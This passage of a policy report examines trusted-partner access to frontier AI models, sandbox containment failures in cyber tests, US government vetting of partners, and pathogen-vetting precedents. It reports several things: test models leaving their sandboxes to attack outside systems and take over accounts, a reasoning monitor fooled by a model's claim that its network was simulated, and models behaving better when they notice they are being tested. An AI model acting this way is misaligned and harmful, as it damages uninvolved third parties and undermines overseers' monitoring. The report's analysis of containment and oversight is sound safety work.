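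The two sets of experiments differed in design, so they may not conflict. A warning may work before a model has committed to a plan and fail afterwards. Anthropic's earlier replays of the PyPI run also suggest that timing matters. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of cases if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. The runs in the Irregular incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a partner can't expect a warning at the start to keep working for that long.

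Newer models do better, at least in simulation. In a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30 percent of the time. These models always stated first that the environment was simulated, correctly this time, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. NTV's *Yapay zeka saldırıdan vazgeçmedi* (2026) reports a similar warning from AISI that some models may behave better because they notice they are being tested. AISI could not readily check Mythos 5.1 itself at first, since The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in September that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access.

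METR could provide a more independent view. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of the Irregular incidents, initially for eight weeks, and AISI also planned a METR review. The report on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

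METR's other work for Anthropic shows why the terms of access matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August risk report using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. Most of the detailed evidence about the Irregular incidents still comes from Anthropic and Irregular, which share responsibility for them. Anthropic's September reversal counts in its favour, because the new account was less flattering than the old one.

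### What the testers and Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following:

- run the model in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation
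- have the model try to escape from the sandbox first, under close supervision
- confirm that the exercise has a solution
- state which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims ("You do not have internet access")
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds

The fourth rule directly addresses the misunderstanding at Irregular. The instruction still applies even if somebody leaves a connection open and makes the claim false.

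Live monitoring is probably the most important of these rules, because it doesn't depend on everyone having set up the exercise correctly. But it has to watch the right thing. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in tests. Another monitor, which reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

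AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and, with help from the NCSC, tightened its network controls, added live monitoring and revised how it designs exercises. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. In its later analysis, AISI (2026) adopted the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is a sensible rule for any partner, given how poorly the models responded to warnings.

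Irregular disabled the faulty exercise, expanded its manual review of runs and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each exercise's set-up with its customers. SC Media's commentary argues that a tester that discovers a faulty configuration months later should also be able to tell each customer which runs used it. Anthropic's missed transcripts suggest that such records would be useful to developers too.

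The UK government has proposed amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. At present, outsiders hear about a containment failure mainly when the organisation responsible chooses to publish it.

### Why the counts are not failure rates

Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's count was ten in 122, or about one in twelve, which is nearly 2,000 times higher. These rates are too far apart for either to be used as the general chance that a model gets out of control.

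The difference comes largely from what each organisation counted. Anthropic's total covers many exercises and models, most of which never came close to reaching an outside system. AISI's total covers two hard exercises with an open connection, and more than a third of the runs used the model that behaved worst. AISI's runs were also not independent, because some models took over accounts that earlier models had left behind. The 19 actions were mostly parts of a few connected efforts, so counting them as 19 separate failures would exaggerate the problem.

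Deciding whether to admit another partner also requires a failure rate per partner-year (one partner holding access for one year), not per run. Two testers are known to have failed, but the rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many organisations hold such access or for how long. The two are also known because they failed, or because someone looked, so they may not be typical. At least one tester, METR, reports that an initial scan of its own tests showed no evidence of models hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

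Ordinary partners could do better or worse than the testers. Most of them run far fewer attack exercises, and a company that checks its own code gives the model little reason to reach other systems. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack. But Glasswing allows penetration testing, and partners who do it may be less prepared than a specialist tester to notice when the model goes beyond the agreed target.

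### Finding such behaviour is what testers are for

AISI tells its critics that it exists to uncover exactly this behaviour. That defence has considerable merit. Before July, Anthropic's own checks had not shown that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. The incidents led to new tests, better monitoring and rules for outside testers, and other developers can learn from the published accounts. If testers had never had the unfiltered model, a hospital or a power company might have been the first to discover the behaviour.

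The answer fits AISI better than Irregular. AISI noticed the activity within days, stopped it and reported it publicly a week later. Irregular's tests produced the same kind of evidence for months, but nobody read it closely enough to recognise it, and Anthropic looked for it only after OpenAI's disclosure.

The GitHub maintainer and the companies that Anthropic's models broke into also bore some of the risk, though they had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Testers could have learned much of what they did without involving them, since Anthropic and AISI later reproduced the behaviour in simulations. Simulated tests have a weakness, because a model that recognises one may act differently on a live network. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says it knows that nothing is real. If testers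 had followed that advice earlier, they would have had less need of an open connection. So the argument justifies testing models with the filters off, but it does much less to justify letting them reach the public internet with nobody watching.

AISI adds that the models were not commercially available in the configuration it used. This should reassure the general public more than it reassures those who rely on trusted partners, because Glasswing partners also use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. They had started to receive it seven weeks before AISI's alert. Anthropic's new rules in August were for testers, and it was still developing equivalent rules for these partners.

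## The US government's list of approved organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself who could use Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the US government was approving the organisations that could use the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials may know things about an applicant that no company could find out, so they could help select partners better. But the government has published neither its criteria nor its list, so it is hard to check whether selection has improved.

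### An executive order without a licence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

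- ask whether a model it is building is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access

The order does not define "trusted partners", as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out. It requires precautions against leaks and disloyal staff while the government has a model, but it does not require equivalent precautions from the partners.

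Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He ruled out using the new framework to create a mandatory licence or clearance for AI models. An earlier plan had given the government 90 days with each model, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq.

### The June restrictions

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export control, to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered people inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

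The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including older and much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but an outside expert agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and found no risk beyond those that other public models already posed.

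The bypass was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners, who already had it with fewer safeguards. Even if the bypass had been serious, it would have been a reason to restrict Fable 5, which anyone could use. The partners lost at least two weeks of their head start.

Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". DW reports that the approval covered more than 100 companies and institutions. The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5* reports that it also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved organisations. So the government was no longer deciding access by nationality but by employer.

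The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers because the government had asked it to start small. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep out foreign nationals. As far as the public knows, the government's concern about Fable 5 ended after Anthropic improved its filter, without any improvement in how users were vetted.

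| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations, in the US and abroad | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers | Anthropic, to comply with the export-control order |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 US organisations | The government |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 customers | OpenAI and the government |
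| 1 July | Fable 5 | Anyone | Anthropic, after the government lifted its controls |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | A group of US organisations | Anthropic, in coordination with the government |
| From 6 October | Mythos models | Applicants who meet published criteria | Anthropic and the government |

### How voluntary the arrangement is

In mid-July the government launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Trump ordered in June to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order gave Gold Eagle no role in deciding who could use a model. But a CNBC report, reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites an unnamed source who said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies' access to new models. The government would have to explicitly approve the partners for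 future releases under Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that any testing is voluntary, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

This is hard to reconcile with what happened in June. Insurance Journal (2026) observed that the administration had disclaimed a licensing regime and then moved to create one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo that Park quotes in *The Federal Gate*. In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part, which sounds much more like notification than approval.

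The White House can still be right that the framework is legally voluntary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that a president cannot create a mandatory licensing system by executive order without a law to support it. A company can therefore decline to take part. But it knows that the Commerce Department can stop it overnight from serving foreigners, which may force it to stop serving everyone. If a developer lets officials amend its partner list under those conditions, its choice is voluntary only in a limited sense.

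CNBC's claim about future releases is less certain because it rests on one or two unnamed people. Quartz (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, repeat CNBC's reporting without adding independent sources. Later events support the weaker claim that the government takes part in choosing Anthropic's partners, though nobody has shown that it chooses them alone. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations while it coordinated wider access with the government, and since October it has reviewed applications with officials.

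By December the companies again played a large part in vetting partners. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes. Even US government security teams must pass them before using the model in Amazon's cloud region for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). In December six developers promised the White House they would hire outside auditors, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the auditors' task as monitoring the safety of the models, not the choice of partners.

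### What is known about the list

In August De Mooy said roughly 100 organisations had access. This figure may refer to the group that the government approved for Mythos 5 in June, rather than being a new count. If all of those organisations were already Glasswing partners, the government had approved about half of the programme's 200 members.

The public knows little about who the approved organisations are. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. They include major corporations and government agencies, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. OpenAI did not name its 20 customers either. It is unclear whether there is a single list, because the two companies' June approvals differed greatly in size and covered different models.

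The government has good security reasons to withhold the names, since a published list would tell attackers which organisations to break into. Those reasons do not apply to the eligibility criteria, which were also unpublished in August. By September, companies were eager to join the "trusted partner" programme, but nobody outside the administration knew how, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

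The framework is also secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration finished it by the 1 August deadline and briefed selected technology companies, but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

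### Allies as trusted partners

The June order cut off foreign partners that Anthropic had admitted only ten days earlier. At the G7 summit in France a few days later, national delegations discussed with Lutnick how some "trusted partners" might regain access. Diplomats cited in The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* said these partners could be countries or companies. The difference matters for safety because if the US approved a whole country, that country's government would decide which of its companies got the model, and Anthropic and US officials might know little about those companies.

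RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the summit produced no clear result. In early July the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). On its page for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic no longer mentions a restriction to US organisations, but it does not say how many foreign ones have access.

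The UK's AISI, which had regularly tested leading models before their release, also lost some of its early access. Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, and in September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from it until US agencies had tested them. The request came shortly before or around the release of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

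A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, enikos.gr's Greek account of the Politico story, says the White House wanted time to protect American systems before sharing the models with partners. The exclusion was not total, because AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

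Excluding AISI removes one of the few independent checks on containment. An official could have given a safety reason for it, since models had attacked outsiders during AISI's own tests two months earlier, but AISI had reported those attacks openly. The main US tester, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, may not provide a public substitute. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told the center in June to stop publishing its assessments.

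### What a government can add

Suppose a small penetration-testing firm applies for access. Its staff have clean records, its clients are real and its security is good, but an intelligence agency knows that a hostile state secretly pays the owner. Anthropic or OpenAI would probably approve this firm, because no questionnaire would reveal the payments. Government officials could refuse it, and would have a good reason not to explain why.

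A government can also compare applications across developers. When companies vet separately, an applicant that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI without either company knowing about the other application. Officials who see both applications would notice. A government can prosecute people who misuse a model, while a developer can usually do little more than close the account and sue.

Officials may also be better at judging which organisations matter most. Aspen Digital, a technology-policy programme, published a proposal by four employees of the US cable company Comcast, who argue that no single company can see the full range of technology used in critical infrastructure. If each developer picks its own partners, whole sectors may get no access. Comcast runs such infrastructure and would benefit from broader access, but the argument is sound, because an AI company has little reason to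 know which software runs a regional water system.

Many critics of the current process accept a role for government. De Mooy thinks security reviews before release are reasonable in principle, and Anthropic has asked for strong rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

These advantages mostly help the government choose partners. Intelligence about an applicant's owner would not have prevented the April leak, which came through a contractor's access. Intelligence about criminal groups, however, might help officials notice a later breach. The government has published nothing showing that it checks partners' suppliers.

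The government's involvement also creates new places from which information can leak. Several agencies may hold a covered model for 30 days, and the clearinghouse collects details of unfixed flaws from many organisations. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for US lawmakers, warns that concentrating this sensitive information in federal systems could attract attackers.

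### Secrecy, incumbents and politics

A single list makes mistakes harder to correct. A hospital that Anthropic wrongly turned down in April could still ask OpenAI, but if the government wrongly turns it down, both companies may have to refuse. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE, who objected more broadly that a few people were gaining control of a very powerful technology without democratic accountability.

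A place on the list also gives a firm a commercial advantage. According to unwire.hk, the consulting firm Booz Allen said that one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in 12 days, work that had previously taken a larger team several months. A competitor without access would struggle to do the work as cheaply. De Mooy calls the list an industrial policy without accountability, and expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil-society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place on it.

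This is a security problem as well as a commercial one. Open-source maintainers look after software that the large partners use, and rural hospitals are among the defenders that Trump's order was meant to help. The reported members are major corporations and agencies, but nobody has published the full list, so the government may have included smaller defenders too. Still, a small utility is unlikely to join a programme when even large companies can't work out how to apply.

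Another worry is that political favour influences these decisions. When the Commerce Department issued its June order, Anthropic was already suing the government, which had labelled it a national security risk after a dispute over military uses of AI. Trump had also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Officials therefore had a possible motive other than safety. But two weeks later they also restricted GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had no such dispute, which makes retaliation a less convincing explanation but does not rule it out. The government did not publish its technical reasons for either decision, so outsiders have little other evidence.

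Fear of retaliation can do harm even if nobody retaliates. AI companies wanted clearer rules but feared that asking for them would bring export controls, according to Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США*, a Russian summary of another Politico report. A developer with that fear may not object when officials add a poorly secured organisation to the list or remove a useful one. RUSI suggests that shared public standards would help, because a company could cite them when refusing such changes.

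Some of Trump's allies objected for a different reason. The investor David Sacks, previously the White House's AI adviser, argued in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that restricting American models could cause the US to lose its lead over China. The government's list does not cover Chinese open-weight models, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the White House told American companies in August that it would not test these models under the framework. CNBC reported that one of them, Kimi K3, had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in general performance in July. General performance is not the same as hacking skill, but if open-weight models catch up in hacking too, approved partners will lose their head start, however well officials chose them.

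### What an outsider would need to check the selection

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defends the lack of fixed rules by saying that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. This is much less true of rules for choosing partners, because a power grid that is critical now will still be critical in six months. It may be true of technical tests for models, whose capabilities change every few months.

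A government can publish its rules while keeping individual cases secret. De Mooy compares AI with encryption, where the US government published the key lengths that brought a product under export control but kept its assessment methods classified. RUSI notes that the EU's AI Act similarly gives the AI Office published legal powers to obtain and evaluate models.

Proposals for open rules overlap a good deal:

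| What outsiders would need to know | Who asks for it | What the US government has published |
|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities bring a model under review | De Mooy, RUSI | Only that the NSA director decides, using a classified test |
| Who is eligible for access | Aspen Digital, De Mooy, RUSI | No criteria |
| How to apply | Aspen Digital | No known procedure as of September |
| What partners must do to handle the model securely | Aspen Digital | No requirements in the order |
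| How to challenge a decision | RUSI, and De Mooy on behalf of developers | No procedure in the order |
| Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes | De Mooy | No requirement in the order |

De Mooy's yearly figures would cover reviews of models. To check the choice of partners, outsiders would need similar figures for applicants, broken down by size and sector, because a list of members doesn't show how many organisations applied. Suppose that 95 of 100 approved organisations were large corporations and the other five were small utilities. If 1,000 small utilities had applied, that would suggest favouritism, or a security standard that small utilities can't meet. If only six had applied, the problem would be that small utilities did not know about the programme or could not use it.

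Even these figures would not show whether officials had good grounds for a refusal based on secret intelligence. To check that, someone with a security clearance who took no part in the original decision would have to read a sample of the files. An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could do this. De Mooy already wants officials to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to publish the required reports.

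Published criteria help dishonest applicants prepare, and Anthropic accepted that risk with its October rules. But Anthropic decides on applications together with the government, which keeps its own criteria secret. A hospital could therefore meet every published requirement, be turned down and never learn what it would have to change.

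## Dangerous pathogens: the record of vetting, and its use for biological AI

The US government publishes its rules for deciding which laboratories may handle dangerous pathogens, along with yearly results. It has vetted these laboratories and their staff since 2003, so the record is much longer than that of any restricted AI model. That record includes serious failures inside approved institutions. Biosecurity researchers and AI developers now want similar checks for biological AI tools, models trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins.

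### How the Select Agent Program works

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates germs and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it. An institution that wants to keep a listed agent must register, describe the work and the rooms, and name everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the institution gets a certificate, which it must normally renew every three years. They can also visit unannounced.

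The FBI checks each person on the list by searching official records for legal bars to access, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the US. The approval lasts three years. The check cannot reveal a plan that does not appear in those records.

Institutions must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A loss means they cannot account for some material. A release includes any exposure of a worker, for example through a spill or an animal bite, even if nothing leaves the building.

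### The figures for 2024

The figures for 2024 came out in September 2025 and are the latest full set in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions at the end of the year | 230 |
| People with approved access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused after the FBI check | 18 |
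| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |

The FBI check led to one refusal for every 234 approvals. Of the 18 people refused, seven were in the US unlawfully and six had serious convictions. Four appealed and lost. Refusals could be rare because the rules discourage unsuitable people from applying or because the check misses them, and these figures don't show which.

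The institution later found the missing material in one of the nine losses and attributed the other eight to poor record-keeping, such as destroying a sample without updating the inventory. This explanation is probably right in most cases, but an institution that can't find a sample has few ways to prove that it destroyed it.

Most of the releases happened outside the vetted institutions. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases. Of the 945 people who received medical attention or monitoring, 876 worked in those laboratories. Hospital laboratories sometimes handle a dangerous agent before they know what is in a patient's sample. None of the releases made anyone ill.

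The programme also reports that since 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no known illness among the public. These figures don't count staff who fell ill and recovered. If 230 institutions were registered in each of those 22 years, which is probably an underestimate, the record covers about 5,000 institution-years. If each institution had a 1 percent chance of harming the public each year, there would have been about 50 cases on average. Since there were no known cases, the true rate is probably below one in 1,700 per institution per year, assuming that somebody would have noticed each case.

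No AI programme has comparable evidence. But the figure measures only harm to the public, and laboratories have lost control of dangerous material without causing such harm. It also leaves out the worst known case, which happened before the vetting programme began.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that five people died and 17 fell ill. Another 10,000 took antibiotics as a precaution, and one mail-sorting centre stayed closed for more than three years.

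The FBI attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases. By 2007 investigators had traced the spores to a batch that Ivins had made and looked after, and they concluded that he acted alone. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that an expert committee confirmed the strain of anthrax but found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from. The FBI's case also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's suspicious hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

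The doubt about Ivins's guilt matters less for judging the vetting, because the spores almost certainly came from a laboratory's stock. Nobody had recorded a natural outbreak of this strain since 1981, but laboratories kept it for research. If Ivins posted the spores, selection failed at his institute, and if somebody else did, selection or custody failed there or at another laboratory.

The rules were much weaker in 2001. Federal regulations covered laboratories that sent or received the listed agents, but a laboratory could keep them without registering, and the FBI did not check its staff. Congress barred certain people from access to the agents in October 2001 and made registration compulsory in 2002.

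The Army had run its own background checks at the institute since at least 2001. A court-ordered panel later concluded that Ivins's "decades-long history of mental problems should have disqualified" him from working with dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare. CBS News' *Panel* reports that he had left this history off his medical forms and that background investigators had not followed up on the clues he did give them.

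The new federal checks did not remove him either. He received a security clearance in September 2004, and the Army withdrew his access to the strain only in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house. The Army did not require periodic reinvestigations until 2009, according to CBS News. Since 2012, federal rules have also required institutions that hold the agents most open to deliberate misuse to assess each person's suitability and keep reviewing it. In 2024, 119 of the 230 institutions held such agents.

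The panel had the advantage of hindsight, and screening for a rare danger produces many false alarms. If one of 9,000 approved people were dangerous, a psychological screen that always identified that person but also flagged 2 percent of the others would flag about 180 harmless scientists. An institution that excluded everyone flagged would lose many good staff, and others might avoid treatment for fear of losing their jobs. So it makes sense to limit what any one insider can do unobserved, in addition to trying to identify dangerous people in advance.

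### Live anthrax that was supposed to be dead

The next two failures happened under the newer rules and involved no bad intentions. In June 2014, scientists in a high-security CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for colleagues in less protected laboratories. They thought they had killed the bacteria, but some may have survived. The mistake potentially exposed dozens of staff, though none fell ill. In its report that July, CDC mainly blamed the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior staff.

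In May 2015 a private laboratory found live anthrax in a sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent out as dead. A Defense Department review two months later found that Dugway had been making this mistake for more than a decade and had sent such samples to 86 laboratories in the US and abroad, a count that later rose. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

Both institutions were registered, and the rules on access, security and reporting applied to them. But those rules did not cover dead samples or require a laboratory to prove that its method of killing bacteria worked. After the incidents, CDC and the Defense Department halted shipments while they reviewed their procedures. In 2017 the government began requiring laboratories to validate their methods and test the results.

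Dugway's mistake is similar to the one at Irregular, where testers told AI models that they were offline without checking the connection. In both cases, competent people relied on a false safety claim. Dugway's staff had been vetted, but the laboratory sent live anthrax to places that nobody had approved to receive it. Despite regular inspections, the problem went undetected for more than ten years, until an outside customer revealed it.

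### Four risk levels for biological AI

Some companies already restrict biological AI in tiers. Google DeepMind lets anyone use its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 online, but gives the model's weights only to non-commercial users, such as academics. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, proposes a general system of this kind. It sorts tools into four levels by how useful they would be for causing harm. A tool that predicts whether proteins will bind to each other might be at the lowest level, while one trained on data about dangerous pathogens and confirmed to work in new experiments might be at the highest.

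The checks also depend on whether users get the whole model or only send requests to the developer's servers:

| Risk of the tool | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

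Checks can be weaker for hosted access because the developer keeps control of the model. Hosted access can also help more people, since they don't need their own powerful computers.

If a vaccine researcher wanted full access to a high-risk model, the developer would first confirm their email address and institution. It would then check a government ID or hold a video call, and look for publications or other links to the scientific community. It would also ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant, and could contact a colleague who knows about it. Many companies that make DNA to order have stricter checks. For sequences resembling a dangerous pathogen's, they often want signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

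Ivins would probably have passed all of these checks. He was an established researcher at a respected government institute, with real projects and colleagues who could confirm them. The checks are better at excluding impostors and people with no scientific reason to use the tool. None of them covers how well the researcher protects the account or the computer that holds the model.

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such checks favour scientists at rich, well-known institutions. They recommend flexible criteria, and one expert they interviewed wanted people, not software, to judge applications. They also warn that small laboratories with high staff turnover may struggle to keep up even the simple checks for low-risk tools, so they want shared platforms to run them. They based the framework on case studies, interviews and a workshop, which helped make it practical but could not show how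 much misuse it would prevent.

### Asking institutions to vouch for scientists

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, apply banks' know-your-customer checks to biological AI. They argue that filters work poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict from a new protein's design whether it would be harmful. A filter can recognise a close relative of a known toxin but may miss something new. They therefore rely more on knowing who the user is, in three tiers:

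- The researcher's institution confirms the person's identity and purpose and vouches for both. The developer decides which institutions it trusts.
- Software compares the model's outputs with known dangerous sequences, and a person reviews any matches.
- The developer looks for patterns over time that do not fit the researcher's stated work.

A user's stated purpose helps to interpret the alerts. Someone developing a flu vaccine has a good reason to generate proteins that look like a flu virus's, but someone who claimed to be studying an unrelated part of human cells would have to explain why they were generating them. Purpose is harder to use this way in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

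Institutions can also sponsor independent researchers. If an institution repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a model, the developer can cut off everyone there. Developers would share lists of banned users to keep a person who lost access to one model from moving to another. The arrangement could start without a new law.

Feldman and colleagues cite the Select Agent Program as a precedent for relying on institutions. But in that programme the FBI also checks every person and government inspectors visit the laboratories. Their basic proposal includes neither, although they suggest that the government could vet individual users of the riskiest models. Ivins's case shows why outside checks matter, since his employer had known him for years and still had not learned about his psychiatric history.

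The threat of a ban gives a university a reason to choose carefully whom it vouches for, but also a reason to keep quiet when it suspects one of its own researchers. A duty to report suspected misuse, with lighter penalties for institutions that come forward, would reduce that problem.

Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution, and that an insider who works slowly and carefully would be hard to catch. They also note that the scheme does nothing about models that anyone can download.

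### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI already limits access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that in May the company began sponsoring access for vetted developers who build tools to detect outbreaks or prepare for pandemics. It also opened the model to selected public-health and biodefence partners of the US and allied governments.

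Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using GPT-Rosalind to help design medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, is using it to speed up work on vaccines, including one for a strain of Ebola that had no licensed vaccine and was causing an outbreak in central Africa. As in Project Glasswing, the partners' missions make them good candidates for a head start. Buntz does not describe how OpenAI checks the partners' security or staff.

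A head start also helps less in biology than in software. A promising vaccine design has to go through trials and manufacturing, and then people have to take it. The coalition aims to develop a vaccine against a new threat in 100 days, and most past vaccines took far longer. If rivals release a similar model within a few months, GPT-Rosalind's partners may have some good candidates by then but few finished products. Safety for biological AI therefore depends more on keeping dangerous capabilities from the wrong people for a long time, which is what trusted-partner access does least well.

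### Where a sample differs from a log-in

With both pathogens and AI, vetted insiders can be dangerous and approved institutions can make honest mistakes. The comparison is weaker for custody, because a laboratory can lock up a sample, while an outsider with a copied log-in can use a model from anywhere.

| | Pathogen sample | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
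| What an outsider needs | The sample, plus skill and a laboratory | A working log-in | A copy of the file |
| Whether anything goes missing | Sometimes | No | No |
| Record of use | Partial, from inventories and entry logs | Every request, if the developer keeps logs | None that the developer can see |
| How to withdraw access | Find the sample | Close the account | Impossible once someone has copied the file |

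The theft of a pathogen, like the theft of an AI log-in, can go unnoticed. Bacteria multiply, so an insider who removes a little of a living culture may leave the inventory looking correct. But the thief still has to carry the material out and grow it safely, whereas an outsider with a stolen log-in can start work within minutes, and so can a hundred others if the thief shares it.

Hosted AI models are easier to monitor than pathogen samples, since nobody can watch everything a scientist does at the bench. Pathogen inspections are also slower. After inspectors discover a serious violation, the Federal Select Agent Program can take up to 10 business days to issue an urgent finding, which would be far too slow for a stolen AI account.

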